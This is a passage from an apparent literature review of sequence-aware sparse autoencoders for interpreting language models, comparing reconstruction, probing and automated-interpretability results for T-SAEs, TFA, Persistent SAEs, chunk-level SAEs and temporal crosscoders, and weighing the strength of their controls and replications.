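The setups differed in several ways, including the weighting of the two reconstruction losses. The weighting can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues used the same weights on Gemma-2-2B, where the two sets of scores agree. They also used Pythia-160M-deduped, a version of the model trained on text with duplicates removed. That difference affects only the Pythia results, but the scores for ordinary SAEs moved only from 0.12–0.13 to 0.15, so removing duplicates would have to affect the T-SAE much more than the others.

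The published scores allow a rough estimate of what share of the active features were high-level, because the score for the whole dictionary is roughly an average of the two groups' scores, weighted by how many features from each group fire in a text. In the original Pythia T-SAE, the overall score of 0.12 implies that about 63% of the active features were high-level. In the retrained one, the overall score of 0.13 implies about 29%. Rounding in the published scores widens these estimates to 50–75% and 14–43%, but the ranges don't overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives about 40% for both versions.

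So the retrained Pythia T-SAE seems to have used its high-level group quite differently. If it relied on fewer high-level features, each was probably stronger, and strong features get worse smoothness scores. Measures that cancel out strength might then show no reversal, but Luo and colleagues don't report them.

The reversal could also be ordinary variation between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues give no error margins for their scores, and Luo and colleagues give margins of 0.01 without saying whether these cover separate runs. Bhalla and colleagues released their trained T-SAEs, so someone could score both groups' SAEs with the same program and texts, which would at least separate differences in training from differences in measurement.

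### Reconstruction from the same number of entries

Luo and colleagues tested whether the Persistent SAE's reconstruction depends on the hundreds of nonzero entries in its state by keeping only the largest entries at each token for every SAE. The table gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

| Model | SAE | 20 entries | 40 entries | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
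| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Pythia-160M | Persistent SAE | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.681 | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Persistent SAE | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.725 |

Luo and colleagues say that with 20 entries the Persistent SAE stays within the range of the standard SAEs. This is true on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B the Persistent SAE falls slightly below both standard SAEs with 20 entries and between them with 40. The test supports the claim that the memory doesn't hurt reconstruction much.

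### A fairer test for TFA, with a worse result

TFA's dense code makes FVE at a given sparsity hard to compare, so Luo and colleagues tested TFA separately in an appendix, with 20 active features in its novel code.

| Model | SAE | FVE | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.94 | 25 million |
| Pythia-160M | Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 25 million |
| Pythia-160M | TFA | 0.91 | 1,086 million |
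| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.73 | 76 million |
| Gemma-2-2B | Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 76 million |
| Gemma-2-2B | TFA | 0.62 | 1,112 million |

The attention module makes TFA nearly seven times as large as Pythia-160M, the model it is supposed to explain.

In Lubana and colleagues' original experiments, TFA matched BatchTopK with a couple of hundred active features per token. With a budget of 20, TFA fell well behind on Gemma-2-2B, even though the prediction should have had much more to contribute at that budget and this version scales it to fit the current activation as closely as possible.

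Luo and colleagues tested only one training recipe. They used the same learning rate for every method and about 500 million tokens, half of what Lubana and colleagues used, and a module with a billion parameters may need longer training or a lower learning rate. They also gave TFA's novel code exactly 20 features at every token, while the other SAEs could move features to the tokens that needed them. In the original experiments, that flexibility made a difference of only about 0.01 on web text, so it probably explains little of the gap. The comparison shows that TFA is an inefficient way to reconstruct activations under a tight budget. It doesn't test whether the predictive code describes context well, which is the main reason to use TFA.

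### What the judge model gets to see

Automated interpretability scores provide no evidence that sequence-aware features are easier to understand. Bhalla and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write and test the feature descriptions, and Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

| Features | Pythia-160M, Bhalla | Pythia-160M, Luo | Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla | Gemma-2-2B, Luo |
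|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| T-SAE, all | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| T-SAE, high-level | – | 0.87 | – | 0.85 |
| T-SAE, low-level | – | 0.89 | – | 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE, slow | – | 0.84 | – | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fast | – | 0.93 | – | 0.89 |
| TFA, novel code | – | 0.74 | – | 0.78 |

The T-SAE never beats BatchTopK here, and slow features score lowest within the Persistent SAE. However, this scoring method may underrate features that follow a topic. Suppose a feature fires on commas in court rulings. A judge that sees only a few words around each comma may describe the feature as "commas" and wrongly predict that it will fire in a recipe. The judge would be more likely to notice the legal context if it saw the whole page.

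In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the judge rated only the momentary strengths of features, and nobody has asked a judge to describe the states of slow features. This is a more serious limitation than short excerpts, which may not be the main problem because the tests used a context length of 1,024 tokens.

The gaps are also smaller than they look. Luo and colleagues list individual scores of 0.86, 0.93 and 1.00, which match 12, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 14. If each feature had 14 test passages, the difference between slow and fast features on Pythia-160M is little more than one passage. Bhalla and colleagues warn that both the descriptions and the scores are very noisy and depend on the judge.

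Wang and colleagues tested descriptions on complete passages of 128 tokens. For each of 1,000 features per SAE, a judge saw four passages where the feature was active and four where it was not. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that fit the description and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones that don't, the feature's score is

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A description that fits three of the active passages and none of the inactive ones scores 0.86. "Text in English" would probably fit all eight passages and score 0. By this measure, Cross-Chunk's features had better descriptions than the features of either token-level SAE. So the ranking of slow and fast features seems to depend partly on whether the test uses tokens or passages. Each team either chose the unit its own method is built around or inherited the unit from earlier work on single tokens.

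### Probes and plots need raw activations beside them

The code of an ordinary SAE or a T-SAE can only make information already in the current activation easier for a simple probe to find. Measuring how much it helps requires comparing a probe on the code with a probe on the raw activation.

Bhalla and colleagues include raw activations in their probing curves and plots, where the activations show a mixture of subject, question and grammar. Wang and colleagues also plot a raw-activation baseline for retrieval, but the improvements they claim in the text are over token-level SAEs. The raw baseline matters more to someone deciding whether to train an SAE at all.

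For TFA and the Persistent SAE, which combine several tokens, the natural comparison is a running average of raw activations.

t-SNE plots are weaker evidence than probes. Luo and colleagues plotted the last 20 tokens of 100 exam questions, which gives 2,000 points but only 100 separate texts. If a code changes slowly, the 20 tokens of each question will be close together whatever the code encodes, so the plot will look clustered. The plot is informative only in showing whether different questions on the same subject end up near each other.

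The plots also depend on which features are included. When Luo and colleagues plotted the slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features, the subjects were clearly separated. As they added faster features, the clusters gradually merged, and with the slowest 80% the plot looked about as mixed as the one for BatchTopK. The 80% includes everything in the 1%, so no subject information had been lost. A dictionary that looks mixed when all its features are plotted may therefore still contain a small group that separates the subjects well.

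Wang and colleagues handled this better by using t-SNE only for display and computing their neighbourhood scores from 50-dimensional versions of the codes, which they produced without subject labels.

### Averaging the features of an ordinary SAE

Averaging an ordinary SAE's feature strengths over recent tokens is one of the most useful controls in this literature, and it takes almost no effort. Luo and colleagues tried three decay rates for this average in their subject test on Gemma-2-2B. The FVE figures below are for decoders refitted to the averaged strengths.

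| Code | FVE | AUC, random 1% of features | AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

With all features available, every averaged code beats the Persistent SAE, even the one with a half-life of one token. The AUC falls again at λ = 0.99, probably because a half-life of 69 tokens carries too much of the previous subject across each join.

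A researcher could use the current BatchTopK code to reconstruct activations and a running average of the same features to track the subject, with no extra training. Luo and colleagues object that averaging ruins the reconstruction, but that matters only if one code has to do both.

The Persistent SAE's remaining advantage is that its slowest features hold most of the subject information. Luo and colleagues also learned a λ for each feature of a finished BatchTopK SAE, but its slowest features did not hold most of that information. They conclude that features and timescales have to be learned together. However, they fitted these λ values with three passes over 890,000 tokens, compared with about 500 million tokens for the Persistent SAE. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have fired about nine times in that sample, which is very little data for learning a decay rate. The conclusion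 may be right, but this control was too small to establish it.

### Separate passages and repeated settings

Wang and colleagues processed passages separately, which is a stronger control for persistence than splicing passages into one document, where attention can still carry information across the joins. If a feature fires in both passages, something in each text must have triggered it, which rules out the kind of carry-over that Bhalla and colleagues suspected when T-SAE features stayed active after the text changed.

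That makes Cross-Chunk's lead in persistence and retrieval more convincing than a smoothness score, although its training task closely resembles both tests. Wang and colleagues also report 32.5% dictionary utilisation for Cross-Chunk, over five times BatchTopK's. This measures how evenly the total strength is spread over the features that fire. Two features with equal shares would score 100%, and two with shares of 90% and 10% would score 69%. A high score doesn't show that the features are meaningful, since features that fired at random would also score well.

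Wang and colleagues' confidence intervals describe variation between test examples, not between training runs, so a lucky run could in principle explain a good result. That is unlikely for high-level features, because several separately trained chunk-level SAEs show the same gain. When Wang and colleagues trained Joint-Chunk with three further settings of the weight on predicting the neighbour, the judge rated between 29.5% and 34.4% of the features as high-level, compared with about 17% for the two token-level SAEs. However, the same judge rated all of these SAEs. The cue-removal test is also a useful check on whether the features respond only to particular words.

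### A shared benchmark

Most of these methods were tested on different tasks, which makes it hard to choose between them. *Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* introduces temporal crosscoders along with TempBench, which is meant to test several architectures on the same tasks, some with artificial data and some with real text.

Temporal crosscoders came first in both artificial settings and two of the four real ones, more than any other architecture. The abstract omits which two real tasks they didn't win and which methods won them. Those results matter most to users whose problems resemble either task, because an ordinary SAE may be good enough for them. In the artificial settings, the researchers know the right answer, but the relevance of these tests depends on how closely the artificial sequences resemble a language model's activations. The benchmark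 and the winning method come from the same paper, so an independent team's results on the benchmark would be valuable.

### Independent tests

The T-SAE is the only one of these methods that at least two other groups have retrained, with mixed results. Luo and colleagues reproduced the steadiness pattern on one of two models. Wang and colleagues trained a T-SAE on a much larger model, and it beat BatchTopK at retrieval but not at producing high-level features or ignoring cue words.

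Neither is an exact replication, because both groups changed the published loss. Each group was also proposing a rival method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline.

Luo and colleagues have also retrained TFA. The published evidence for the Persistent SAE, the chunk-level SAEs and the temporal crosscoders comes from the teams that designed them. Other researchers have begun to use T-SAEs. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies them to models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It assumes that high-level features are stable, so it shows interest in the method but does not test it.

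The table sets the main claims beside the best evidence for each.

| Claim | Test | Control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The T-SAE's high-level features are steadier | Smoothness score and three measures that cancel out strength | Matryoshka SAE with the same split | The order reversed on Pythia-160M after retraining |
| The T-SAE makes topic easier to read | Probes for subject and question | Probes on raw activations | Layout and phrasing can also identify a question |
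| TFA separates context from new information | Similarity to slow and fast parts of the signal | A version with only the predictive code | A plain running average might do the same |
| The Persistent SAE gathers subject information in its slow features | Probe on the slowest 1% | Averaged features of an ordinary SAE | The learned-decay control had very little training data |
| Mean-Chunk finds more high-level features | Blinded judge, 1,000 features per SAE | Same text and dictionary size | One judge, and a much tighter budget per token |
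| Cross-Chunk follows content between passages | Retrieval with few shared words | Passages processed separately | The test resembles the training task |
| Temporal crosscoders detect backtracking better | TempBench | Conventional SAEs and other sequence-aware methods | A list of phrases or a probe might do as well |
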